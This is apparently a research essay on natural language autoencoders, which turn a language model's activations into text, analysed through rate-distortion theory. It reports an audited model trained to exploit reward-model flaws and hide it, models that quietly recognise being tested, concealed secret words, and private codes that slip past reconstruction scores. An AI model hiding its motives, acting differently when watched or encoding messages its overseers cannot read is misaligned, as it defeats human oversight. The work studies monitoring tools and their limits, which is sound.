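But we can't identify the spread of variance from a single score, because very different spreads fit the same score. The table gives the Gaussian bound for four hypothetical ways of spreading the same total variance over 3,584 directions.

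| Spread of the variance | Bits needed for an FVE of 0.70 | Directions that get any bits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in all 3,584 directions | 3,100 | 3,584 |
| Equal in 520 directions, none elsewhere | 450 | 520 |
| The $k$-th direction has $1/k$ of the variance of the first | 500 | 700 |
| 80 per cent shared equally by 50 directions, the rest spread evenly | 75 | 50 |

In the last row, 75 bits, or about 25 tokens of ordinary English, would be enough. The other 3,534 directions together hold a fifth of the variance and get no bits. The score of 0.70 alone doesn't show whether the description covers 700 directions or 50.

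Researchers can collect many activations, compute the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, and apply reverse water-filling to those eigenvalues. The result is only an upper limit on the rate needed to encode the true source.

### Why real states need fewer bits

For a given variance, the Gaussian is the hardest source to describe under squared error. Cover and Thomas set the proof as an exercise, which places the rate of any source with variance $\sigma^2$ between two limits:

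$$h(X) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e D) \;\le\; R(D) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}.$$

The Gaussian formula is the upper limit. A Gaussian reaches it because it has the most differential entropy of any distribution with the same variance. Any other distribution has some regularity that a code can exploit. In the extreme case, a number is always either $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$, and one bit reproduces it exactly. With a Gaussian of the same variance, one bit leaves at least a quarter of the variance as error. A direction in a hidden state that mainly records whether the text is in French might be closer to the two-valued case than to a Gaussian.

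Variance can also be concentrated in a few vectors instead of a few directions. In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found rare activations far longer than the typical ones. As an invented example, if one activation in a thousand were a hundred times as long as the rest, and these outliers were all the same vector, they would account for about 91 per cent of the total variance. A report that conveyed only "outlier" or "not an outlier" would then score an FVE of 0.91 at an average of 0.011 bits, while giving no other information about 999 of every thousand activations.

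The published scores avoid this problem because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1 before they compute the error. The scores therefore also leave out any information carried by an activation's length. The rescaling hardly affects the calculation for equal variances, since nearly all Gaussian vectors with 3,584 components of equal variance have the same length to within a few per cent.

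The number of bits given by the Gaussian formula also grows without limit as the error shrinks, whereas a decoder with the model's weights never needs more bits than it takes to identify the preceding text. For a passage of 1,000 tokens at 3 bits each, about 3,000 bits would determine the state exactly. The equal-variance Gaussian formula gives slightly more than that for an FVE of only 0.70, and about 11,900 bits for 0.99. The decoder in a natural language autoencoder starts as a copy of the model's lower layers, so it initially has those weights.

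The true curve for real activations is much harder to find than the Gaussian one. According to *A Survey of Learn-to-Compute Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the rate-distortion function has an exact formula only in a few special cases. The classical numerical method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, alternates between improving the encoder and updating the overall frequencies of the reconstructions. It needs a finite list of possible values, so a continuous source must first be cut into cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Cutting each of 3,584 coordinates in half already gives $2^{3{,}584}$ cells.

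The newer methods in the survey train neural networks to represent the encoder and the distribution of its outputs, then estimate the rate from samples. The computation they need grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. One method, the rate-distortion variational autoencoder, gives an upper bound on the true rate-distortion function. Applying it to stored activations could show how much lower the real requirement is than the Gaussian one, although Wu and colleagues say large-scale applications remain difficult.

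### When the important component is small

All these calculations give the fewest bits a report needs to keep the *total* squared error within a given limit. Reverse water-filling also shows what such a report leaves out. Take four independent Gaussian components with variances of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1. Suppose an overseer cares about the last one, because its sign indicates whether the state represents the conversation as a test. The table shows how the best encoder divides its bits among the components as the water level falls.

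| Water level | Bits for variance 100 | Bits for variance 10 | Bits for variance 1 | Bits for variance 0.1 | Total bits | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 0.810 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.972 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.996 |
| 0.025 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 0.999 |

With about 5 bits, the report explains 97 per cent of the variance but carries no information about the last component. The encoder allocates nothing to that component until it has used about 10 bits on the others, and doesn't give it a full bit until the total reaches 14, although a single bit would be enough to convey its sign.

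An encoder could put that bit first. If it uses one of its 5 bits for the sign and divides the other four between the two largest components, the FVE falls from 0.972 to about 0.955. This report has a larger squared error, but it is the only one of the two that answers the overseer's question. Training that rewards a high FVE would push the encoder away from this report.

The score is also nearly useless for detecting the omission. The last component makes up 0.1 of a total variance of 111.1, so describing it perfectly would raise the FVE by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide a gain that small.

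The example shows that a description can have a high FVE and still lose one particular fact completely. It does not prove that safety-relevant content has low variance in real models. It also assumes that the components are independent, which makes the loss as bad as it can be. If the fourth component were correlated with the first, a description of the first would also reveal something about the fourth.

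### One report instead of a long series

Codes are guaranteed to come close to the bound only when they encode many originals together. Cover and Thomas illustrate the gap by encoding a single Gaussian number with one bit. The best code uses the bit for the number's sign, and the reader then guesses the average of that half of the distribution, about $0.8\sigma$ or $-0.8\sigma$. The mean squared error is $0.363\sigma^2$, while the bound is $0.25\sigma^2$. The code therefore has an FVE of 0.64, compared with 0.75 at the bound.

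Grouping helps even when the numbers are independent, because describing each number separately divides the space of possible lists into rectangular boxes, which cover a sphere less efficiently than rounder cells do. Even with very fine steps and perfect coding of the steps, rounding each number separately uses $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(\pi e/6) \approx 0.25$ bits per number more than the bound, or about 900 bits over 3,584 numbers.

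A report describes a single hidden state, so the encoder can't compress that state jointly with many others. This matters less when the state has thousands of similar components, which the encoder can treat jointly as one long block, than when most of its content lies in a few directions, as in the four-component example.

However, the bound holds as a lower limit even for a single report. It therefore reliably rules out some results, such as an FVE above 0.63 from 150 tokens on an equal-variance source, but a real report may be unable to achieve a result that the bound allows.

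The proof that good codes exist gives no practical way to build one. In the proof, the encoder and decoder share a randomly drawn codebook, and the encoder sends the number of the first entry that matches the input closely enough. For a 450-bit message, the codebook would have more than $10^{135}$ entries. A verbaliser has to use English instead, and its training limits how well it can learn to do so.

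Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raised the FVE on Gemma-3-27B from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half of reinforcement learning. If the states were equal-variance Gaussians, the higher score would require 2.6 times as many bits as the lower one. The activations came from the same model throughout, so the improvement must have come from the writer and the reader of the descriptions. The first score was therefore a poor measure of how compressible the states were, and the second may still be well short of the limit.

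Even codecs that don't have to produce English can use far more bits than the bound requires. *Rate-Distortion Optimization for Transformer Inference* (de Andrade, Harell and Bajić, 2026) splits a transformer between two devices and trains a codec to compress the activations that the first sends to the second, trading the number of bits against errors on the model's task. To assign short codes to common values, the codec needs an entropy model, a network that predicts how probable each value is. Errors in those predictions waste bits, and according to the paper, limits on the entropy model often leave the rate orders of magnitude above the entropy of the data being encoded.

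They also found that activations from deeper layers took more bits to encode at the same level of task error. This is because the values became harder to predict. Their entropy cannot have risen, since each layer is a deterministic function of the one before. More complex entropy models did not reliably help, and the simplest of the proposed codecs outperformed more complex methods. de Andrade and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that a more complex entropy model can fit its training data and still predict new activations poorly.

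Finally, the bound applies to distortion averaged over states. Cover and Thomas show that a good code for long blocks keeps the distortion of almost every block close to the target, but this guarantee does not extend to a single report. An encoder with very low average distortion can describe ordinary conversations almost perfectly and still fail badly on one in a thousand, which may be the one an overseer most needs to understand.

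## Squared error as the distortion measure: what text descriptions of activations keep and lose

The rate-distortion bound gives the fewest bits that could preserve most of a hidden state's variance, but it doesn't show whether English text can preserve that much. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) test this by turning activations into paragraphs and the paragraphs back into activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026. A separate trained model writes the paragraphs, so they are descriptions rather than self-reports.

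### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser is a complete copy whose prompt asks for a description of a vector and has a placeholder token where the vector belongs. The software replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant, and the verbaliser then writes a few short paragraphs, sampling one token at a time. The reconstructor is a copy of only the lower layers, up to the one the activation came from. Those paragraphs are its only information about the activation. After it reads them, a learned matrix and offset convert its hidden state at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

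Training minimises the average squared error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the activation, $V$ the verbaliser, $z$ the description and $R$ the reconstructor. The researchers rescale every activation to length 1. When the reconstruction has length 1 too, the error depends only on the angle $\theta$ between the two vectors and equals $2(1-\cos\theta)$, as Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out. An angle of 45 degrees gives an error of 0.59 and a right angle gives 2.

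The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the true activations as targets. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because its output is sampled text. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector. Training then makes the descriptions whose vectors have the smallest errors more likely.

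Plain copies of the model make a bad starting point, because the verbaliser has not been trained to read an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then fine-tuned the verbaliser to produce each list from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with gains roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps.

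The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. The warm start sets the style, and a penalty for drifting from it helps keep the text in English. In some early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE went up.

### Evidence that the descriptions carry real content

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks in which they knew what the activation should contain. Scores rose during training, although training rewarded only reconstruction. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification task for Claude Opus 4.6. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three but the best results on four of the five tasks, so FVE is a poor way to compare NLAs for different models. A language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tasks measure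 progress in training but don't show that an NLA is needed to solve them.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether the text follows the vector by giving verbalisers vectors that no text had produced. They used the word-analogy test, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give "queen", with activations from four open models. When they took the activations at the words themselves, the expected fourth word appeared in 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions and the subtracted word almost never did. Guessing from one of the added words does not seem to explain this, because the answer still appeared in 77 to 82 per cent of descriptions for analogies where that word's own activation never led to it. In another test, they subtracted a model's activations from those of a version fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. For most of these fine-tuned models, descriptions of the difference contained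 the secret word.

Edited descriptions can also change what a model does. Given the first line of a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned that word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation at the line break. About half the time, the line then ended in "mouse" or "house". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

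The edit could have just made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and steered the model with the difference. This edit contained no number for the model to repeat, yet odd answers became much more common. A random vector had a weaker effect. However, the behaviour varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

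Descriptions have also led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and the descriptions mentioned that language long before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found examples with the prompt translated into English and the response left in the original language.

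The hardest test was an auditing game with a known answer. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the reward model, the program that scores its answers during training, and to hide this. An AI agent then tried to find the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents without an NLA, even when they had other interpretability tools.

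That is a clear improvement, although the agents with an NLA still failed in more than five-sixths of their attempts. The results also depended on the layer. An NLA just before the middle of the model produced references to reward models, but one two-thirds of the way through did not. The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained traces of the hidden motive, and some of what it wrote may have come from those weights rather than from the activation.

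### Signs of testing that the model never mentioned

Anthropic has used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model represents its situation as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, produced a description for each token, and had another model check the descriptions for references to an evaluation. They flagged a transcript if at least one description contained such a reference. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both about designing evaluations, so the researchers treated about 4 per cent as the noise level.

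The rate exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6. In 7 of those 10, the model's own text never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports a rate of 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16 per cent on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. In real conversations with users, the rate was below 1 per cent.

No one can look up what the model actually believed, so the researchers checked whether the rate changed when the belief should have changed. Besides the comparison with real use, they steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness with vectors derived without an NLA, and the rate rose or fell accordingly. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise. They don't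 treat the rate as a probability, because the rule of flagging a transcript on any one of 50 tokens is arbitrary.

In a simulated blackmail scenario, the model's text mentioned testing more often than descriptions of its activations did. Part of the reason is that the descriptions covered only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand, and so few a number will rarely include tokens near a sentence about testing. But even descriptions of activations right next to such a sentence didn't mention a test. A description that doesn't mention testing is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the situation as a test.

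Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for using an NLA rather than the simpler method of asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was an evaluation. A model that answers a follow-up question can reread the whole conversation and draw a conclusion it had not drawn at the time, and it might also answer dishonestly. They speculate that the verbaliser has less material for new inferences because it receives only one vector. Its reward also doesn't depend on what the original model would disclose.

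### High scores from false descriptions

NLA descriptions contain many confabulations. In one example from the Anthropic paper, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, a judge model found support in the text for 64 per cent of claims about theme, 28 per cent of claims about named people or things, and 24 per cent of claims about details. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the FVE rose.

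Other researchers tested how far the descriptions depend on the guesses that Claude supplies for the warm start. They used Anthropic's code to train several NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, changing only those guesses. In the simplest version, every guess included an added sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbaliser reliably repeated the sentence after the warm start, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. Because the sentence appeared in every description, it revealed nothing about any particular activation, and it used up part of the 150-token limit. Training on squared error can therefore remove text that carries no information.

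It was much worse at removing falsehoods. In the main experiment, the researchers told Claude to make every statement in its guesses false but related to the text. Claude Opus 4.8 later checked the claims in 1,000 descriptions from each NLA against the original texts, giving partial credit for claims that were partly right.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE of the reconstructor on Claude's guesses | 0.61 | 0.33 |
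| FVE of the full NLA after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, although more than 99 per cent of one's claims were still false. The ordinary NLA's claims also became less truthful as its reconstructions improved.

This is possible partly because a few true words account for most of the reconstruction's accuracy. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write only falsehoods. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each guess, the one about the last token, still reached an FVE of 0.67. The online essay *some observations about nla explanations* reports a similar test with the released NLA for Gemma 3 12B. That NLA's descriptions usually give the type of document in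 the first paragraph, quote some context in the second and discuss the last token in the third. Deleting the third paragraph made the reconstruction much worse, while deleting the first two had little effect.

False statements in a description may also carry information. If they vary with the input text in a regular way, the reconstructor can learn in training which activations they accompany. In Shannon's theory, a witness who always gives the opposite of the true answer conveys as much information as an honest one, provided the listener knows about the habit. A human reader, who hasn't learned the pattern, would be misled.

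The same researchers also trained an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of describing it. Given the real tokens, the reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81. The verbaliser was bad at recovering those tokens, and the full NLA started at 0.19, but reinforcement learning raised it to 0.67. Its output was mostly invented prose that often had the right subject or tone and ended on the right word or phrase.

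These experiments used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. A far larger share of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims were true, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. This suggests that a more capable verbaliser is more truthful, and it is further evidence that the FVE doesn't measure truth.

### Which claims the reconstruction depends on

A more precise test changes one claim at a time. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) applied this test to 1,517 specific claims from descriptions by the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Another model rewrote each description, replacing one claim with a false alternative and keeping everything else the same. Dingeto counted a claim as grounded if the change lowered the reconstruction score by more than a set threshold. The score runs from 0 at chance to 1 for a perfect match, and the original descriptions averaged 0.84.

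Only 2.1 per cent of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2 per cent at 0.02 and 1.6 per cent at 0.10. For the other claims, the reconstruction was about equally good whether the description contained the true version or another version, so training could do little to favour the true one.

The figure of about 2 per cent is a lower bound, because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a control with topics that the activations encoded, the score identified the right topic only 28 per cent of the time. A claim can therefore fail the test even if it reflects information in the activation. Dingeto puts more weight on a comparison that doesn't involve the verbaliser. Probes on single activations recovered the gist of the text about three times as accurately as specific facts, at roughly 18 per cent against 6 per cent after correction for chance.

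Dingeto concludes that most of the specifics are missing from the activation. The injectivity theorem supports a weaker reading, in which the activation still determines the whole text in principle, but not in a form a linear probe can use. Some specifics become easier to read in later layers. For claims the NLA got wrong, the model's own output matrix ranked the true word among its top 50 candidates 0.6 per cent of the time at the layer the NLA reads, and 10.1 per cent near the end of the model.

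Dingeto also altered whole descriptions to find out which kinds of words the score depends on.

| Change to the description | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Mask content words | 4% |

The score depends on meaning, since paraphrasing the description changes it little and removing the content words lowers it sharply. Together with the results for single claims, this indicates that the reconstructor mostly uses the description's general meaning and makes little use of individual facts.

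Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had run a related test by deleting claims. Removing a true claim raised the error more than removing a false one, and removing a false claim related to the topic raised it more than removing an unrelated false one. Both patterns were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. They found repetition more useful, because claims that appear in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. In practice, the researchers look for recurring themes and distrust single details.

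### Private codes and a remedy

A claim can be false even when the reconstruction depends on it. To study this, Dingeto trained small transformers on stories made from a template, so the true contents were always known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the verbaliser's description placed her at a market with a mirror. Replacing either "market" or "mirror" made the reconstruction clearly worse, so both words helped the reconstructor even though they were wrong.

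Dingeto calls such words private codes, and they appeared in all five runs with the standard training method. In the affected parts of the template, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 30 to 80 percentage points. A second reconstructor that had never seen that verbaliser's output depended far less on the code words. The share of grounded claims in those parts fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while the true claims kept their effect. The codes were therefore a convention between one verbaliser and one reconstructor. They carried information about the activation, but not what an English speaker would understand from them.

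The larger NLAs show little sign of a hidden code so far. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. This drop did not grow during training, though they think enough optimisation would probably produce a hidden code eventually. Dingeto's paraphrases of the Qwen descriptions also kept most of the score. These tests would detect a code that depends on exact wording, but they are less suited to detecting a false statement that keeps its effect when rephrased, which the false warm start seems to have produced.

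Dingeto tried to fix the problem by rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims. The reward went up because the verbaliser learned to merge and repackage its sentences, but individual claims showed no improvement when checked separately. Training the model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions was worse, because it removed information that probes could previously read.

The method that worked trains the model under study. It is called RECAP, and it adds small linear predictors that must read chosen facts from the hidden state while the model learns to predict text:

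$$\min\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}.$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the next token, the second is the predictors' error, and $w$ sets how much that error counts. In the story experiments, new verbalisers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time and the codes disappeared. Prediction loss rose by 0.001 nats.

The results were less complete on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, with 64 chosen words. A new probe ranked a word present in the recent text above an absent one 97 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with 77 to 80 per cent without RECAP. The share of the verbaliser's reported words that were present also rose, from about 6 per cent to only 44 to 46 per cent. The verbaliser's descriptions still omitted much of what the probe could detect.

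The probe is also harder to fool than the reconstruction score. Dingeto simulated an attacker who replaces a true word in a description with a false one chosen to keep the score high. This removed about 87 per cent of the penalty that a random false word would incur. A probe on the RECAP model still separated true words from false ones with 95 per cent accuracy in pairwise comparisons, but did no better than chance without RECAP.

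RECAP has to be part of training, and its benefit mostly disappears within a few hundred steps of further training without the predictors. It also covers only the chosen facts, so an overseer with a fixed list of questions could use it, but it would miss anything not on the list. And it shows only that the model stores a fact, which the model may not use when it acts.

### More training, less useful descriptions

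Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested on Qwen3-8B whether longer training, which lowers squared error, also makes the descriptions more useful to an auditor. One group of tests covered a blogger's age, a book's period, and the native language of someone writing in English. The model could use these facts to predict text but was bad at reporting them. It answered more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text itself, for almost every wording of the question.

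The descriptions cannot have contained more Shannon information about the author than the text did, except for whatever the verbaliser's weights supplied, but they made that information easier for Qwen3-8B to use. A stronger reader needs less help, and Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B when given only the text. The test also shows that a model's ordinary answer can leave out something its activations represent, even when the model has no evident reason to hide it.

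Bazzani and Mossing then followed the scores, averaged over twelve runs, through 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, two of them declined while the reconstruction reward kept improving. One was the test of a book's historical period. The other measured whether the description mentioned a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem that the model had to answer without written working.

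They suggest three reasons why useful information might fail to appear:

- The activation may not contain it. Scores for a blogger's age, and for whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, hardly responded to further training or to better designs.
- The activation may contain it, but mentioning it may not help the reconstruction much. Longer training then replaces it with something that helps more, which would explain the two declining scores.
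- Training may reward it, but the verbaliser may not have learned to report it yet. Tests with secret words and artificially inserted concepts kept improving for most of the run.

The second reason is the most serious for an auditor because the problem is the squared error itself. More computing power would produce descriptions that score better but leave out more of what the auditor wants.

Their improved method gives the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a weighted average of the activations at earlier positions. The reconstructor still has to reproduce only one layer. For the final 50 training steps, Claude Opus 4.8 also rewards true claims and penalises false ones. The new NLA beat the original on most of the tests, and far more of its claims about the text were true. It did not improve on the tests involving the blogger's age or the misleading hints, and the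 final phase made it less sensitive to inserted concepts.

That final phase has to be short, because when Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. A verbaliser can easily avoid errors by replacing "indie music blog in Washington DC" with "music listing", but the description is then less informative. The judge can check only claims about the text and its likely continuation. Claims about the model's inner state are neither rewarded nor penalised, so this training does not directly encourage accuracy in them.

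### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that no reconstruction score could fix this, because reconstruction tests the wrong thing. They divide a description into clauses that identify a state and clauses that characterise it. Suppose a description mentions words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding how to soften bad news. The quoted words identify the state and may be all the reconstructor needs. The remark about bad news characterises what the state does. Replacing that remark with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector.

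Researchers can also test an explanation by intervening on a model's hidden states. In an earlier Anthropic study, a model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and researchers thought it first represented Texas. When they replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, this test could have exposed the error.

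Šekrst and Geld read the deletion experiment in the same way. True claims mattered most, followed by false claims on the right topic, as one would expect if the score measured closeness and not truth. The deleted claims were also all about the text, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's reasoning. In experiments reported in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) found that descriptions identify their activation much more reliably than they distinguish a true account from a similar false one.

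The steering results are the obvious counter-evidence, since editing "reward" to "penalty" changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words pointed to a state that affected the answer. But that state might be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain numbers, and each could respond to steering in the same way. They make a similar point about evaluation awareness. The three checks show that something in the model varies with testing, but it could be a belief that the situation is a test or a representation of artificial-looking prompts.

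Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They recommend NLAs as a source of hypotheses and back up their case studies with other evidence, such as steering, the faulty training data or a trace of which features influenced an answer. They also acknowledge that the verbaliser could infer things the activation does not encode. They largely agree with Šekrst and Geld about what the score proves, but disagree about how much the descriptions are worth when no other test is available. Šekrst and Geld say this is the case for the behaviours that matter most, such as deception and hidden goals.

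The auditing game partly answers this objection, because the hidden goal was known and descriptions helped agents find it. It shows that characterising claims are sometimes right, but it gives no error rate for a model whose goals nobody planted. For evaluation awareness, the objection matters less to a developer who only wants to know which tests look artificial to the model, since they can use a signal that varies with artificiality, whatever its exact content. But concluding that the model behaved well *because* it believed it was being watched requires the stronger claim, which the three checks don't establish.

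Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for using a description as evidence. Researchers should test a sample of its characterising claims by intervening on the model, report identifying and characterising claims separately, and publish the rate of false claims among those they can check. They treat that rate as a minimum for the claims nobody can check. They also suggest a test based on the rhyming experiment, in which an auditor edits one characterising clause and runs both versions of the description through the reconstructor. If the reconstructed vector hardly changes, the score doesn't support the clause. Otherwise, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two vectors and see whether its behaviour changes in the way the clause implies.

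### What squared error rewards

Much of an activation's variance seems to come from the last few words and the general subject. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, which is within the range of Anthropic's NLAs. A description could therefore reach an FVE of 0.6 or 0.7 by conveying the topic, the style and the last word, while adding nothing about the model's reasoning that a reader of the transcript would not already know.

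This fits the prediction from reverse water-filling that an encoder with too few bits will use them on the components with the most variance. Descriptions still included some safety-relevant content, such as references to testing and to reward models, either because that content moved the activation far enough or because it came with other text that did. Squared error weights a fact by how far it moves the vector, regardless of how important the fact is to an overseer.

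How much variance a fact accounts for also depends on the training texts. Suppose that an activation shifts by a distance $\Delta$ in one direction whenever the conversation is a test, and that a share $q$ of the training conversations are tests. That direction then contributes

$$q(1-q)\,\Delta^2$$

to the total variance. If half the conversations are tests, the contribution is $0.25\,\Delta^2$. If one in a thousand is a test, it is about $0.001\,\Delta^2$, or 250 times smaller, although the shift in each test is just as large. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLAs for Claude on a mixture that was about 95 per cent general text of the kind used in pre-training. In such a mixture most of the variance between activations probably comes from differences of subject and style, and anything that occurs only in rare conversations has little effect on the average error, however clearly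 the model represents it.

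## Distortion measures built on behaviour, decisions and rare harms

Squared error gives little weight to anything rare or faint. Researchers could instead score a report by whether it preserves the model's next words, helps a reader predict the model's behaviour, or leads an overseer to the right decision. Each choice changes what a short report should contain.

### The model's next words

Suppose a reader can turn a report back into a vector $\hat{h}$, as an NLA's reconstructor does. Researchers can put that vector into the model in place of the original state $h$, run the remaining layers, and compare the token probabilities. The usual comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

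$$d(h, \hat{h}) = \sum_y p(y \mid h) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid h)}{p(y \mid \hat{h})},$$

which has the same form as the waste from a badly matched codebook. If the original state gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, and the reconstruction gives each of them 0.5, the divergence is 0.28 bits.

Under this measure, a good report keeps whatever affects the model's output and can omit the rest, even if the rest makes up most of the hidden state's variance. Averaging the divergence over a long continuation also accounts for content that affects the output several sentences later.

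The two measures can disagree sharply. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) found this in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* by editing activations, without using text descriptions. They gave two open models stories about moral conflicts and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. In one version of the prompt, the user suggested that the author was. A small network then edited the activations after the middle layer so that the model would respond to one version as if it had read the other.

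Training this network on squared error instead of KL divergence reproduced the activations better but the output probabilities worse. For DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the edits closed 20.4 per cent of the gap in KL divergence between the two prompts after training on squared error, compared with 47.8 per cent after training on KL divergence. For Gemma-4-E4B, training on squared error left the output further from the target than making no edit.

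The user's suggestion lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3 to 62.5 per cent, but Im and colleagues found an explicit acknowledgement of it in only 113 of 500 responses. Output probabilities can therefore reveal an influence that is missing from the model's text.

The KL divergence is still poor at detecting rare harms. Suppose the original state gives a probability of 0.001 to a harmful action, such as deleting a log file, and the state reconstructed from the report gives it 0.0001. The reconstructed probability is ten times too low, but the divergence is only 0.002 bits, about 140 times smaller than in the "yes" or "no" example. Im and colleagues also compared probabilities only over the most likely tokens and the token in the fixed response. This makes the calculation manageable but can leave out an unlikely harmful token.

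The measure also misses content that has no effect on the current output, such as a plan whose trigger has not appeared. It needs a reader that produces a vector, so a person cannot be the reader.

### What the model would do if something changed

A different test asks whether a report helps its reader predict the model's behaviour in changed circumstances. Let $e$ be a change to the prompt, $B_e$ what the model does after the change, and $\hat{B}_e(R)$ what the reader predicts from the report $R$. The distortion is the share of wrong predictions:

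$$d = \Pr_e\left[\hat{B}_e(R) \ne B_e\right].$$

A good report under this measure names the features of the situation that the behaviour depends on. If a model refuses a request because of one alarming word, the report should mention that word so that a reader can predict that the model would comply without it.

The reader can often predict a good deal from the transcript alone, so the useful figure is the improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, define the normalised simulatability gain as

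$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the reader's accuracy with or without the explanation. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error and the gain is 0.3.

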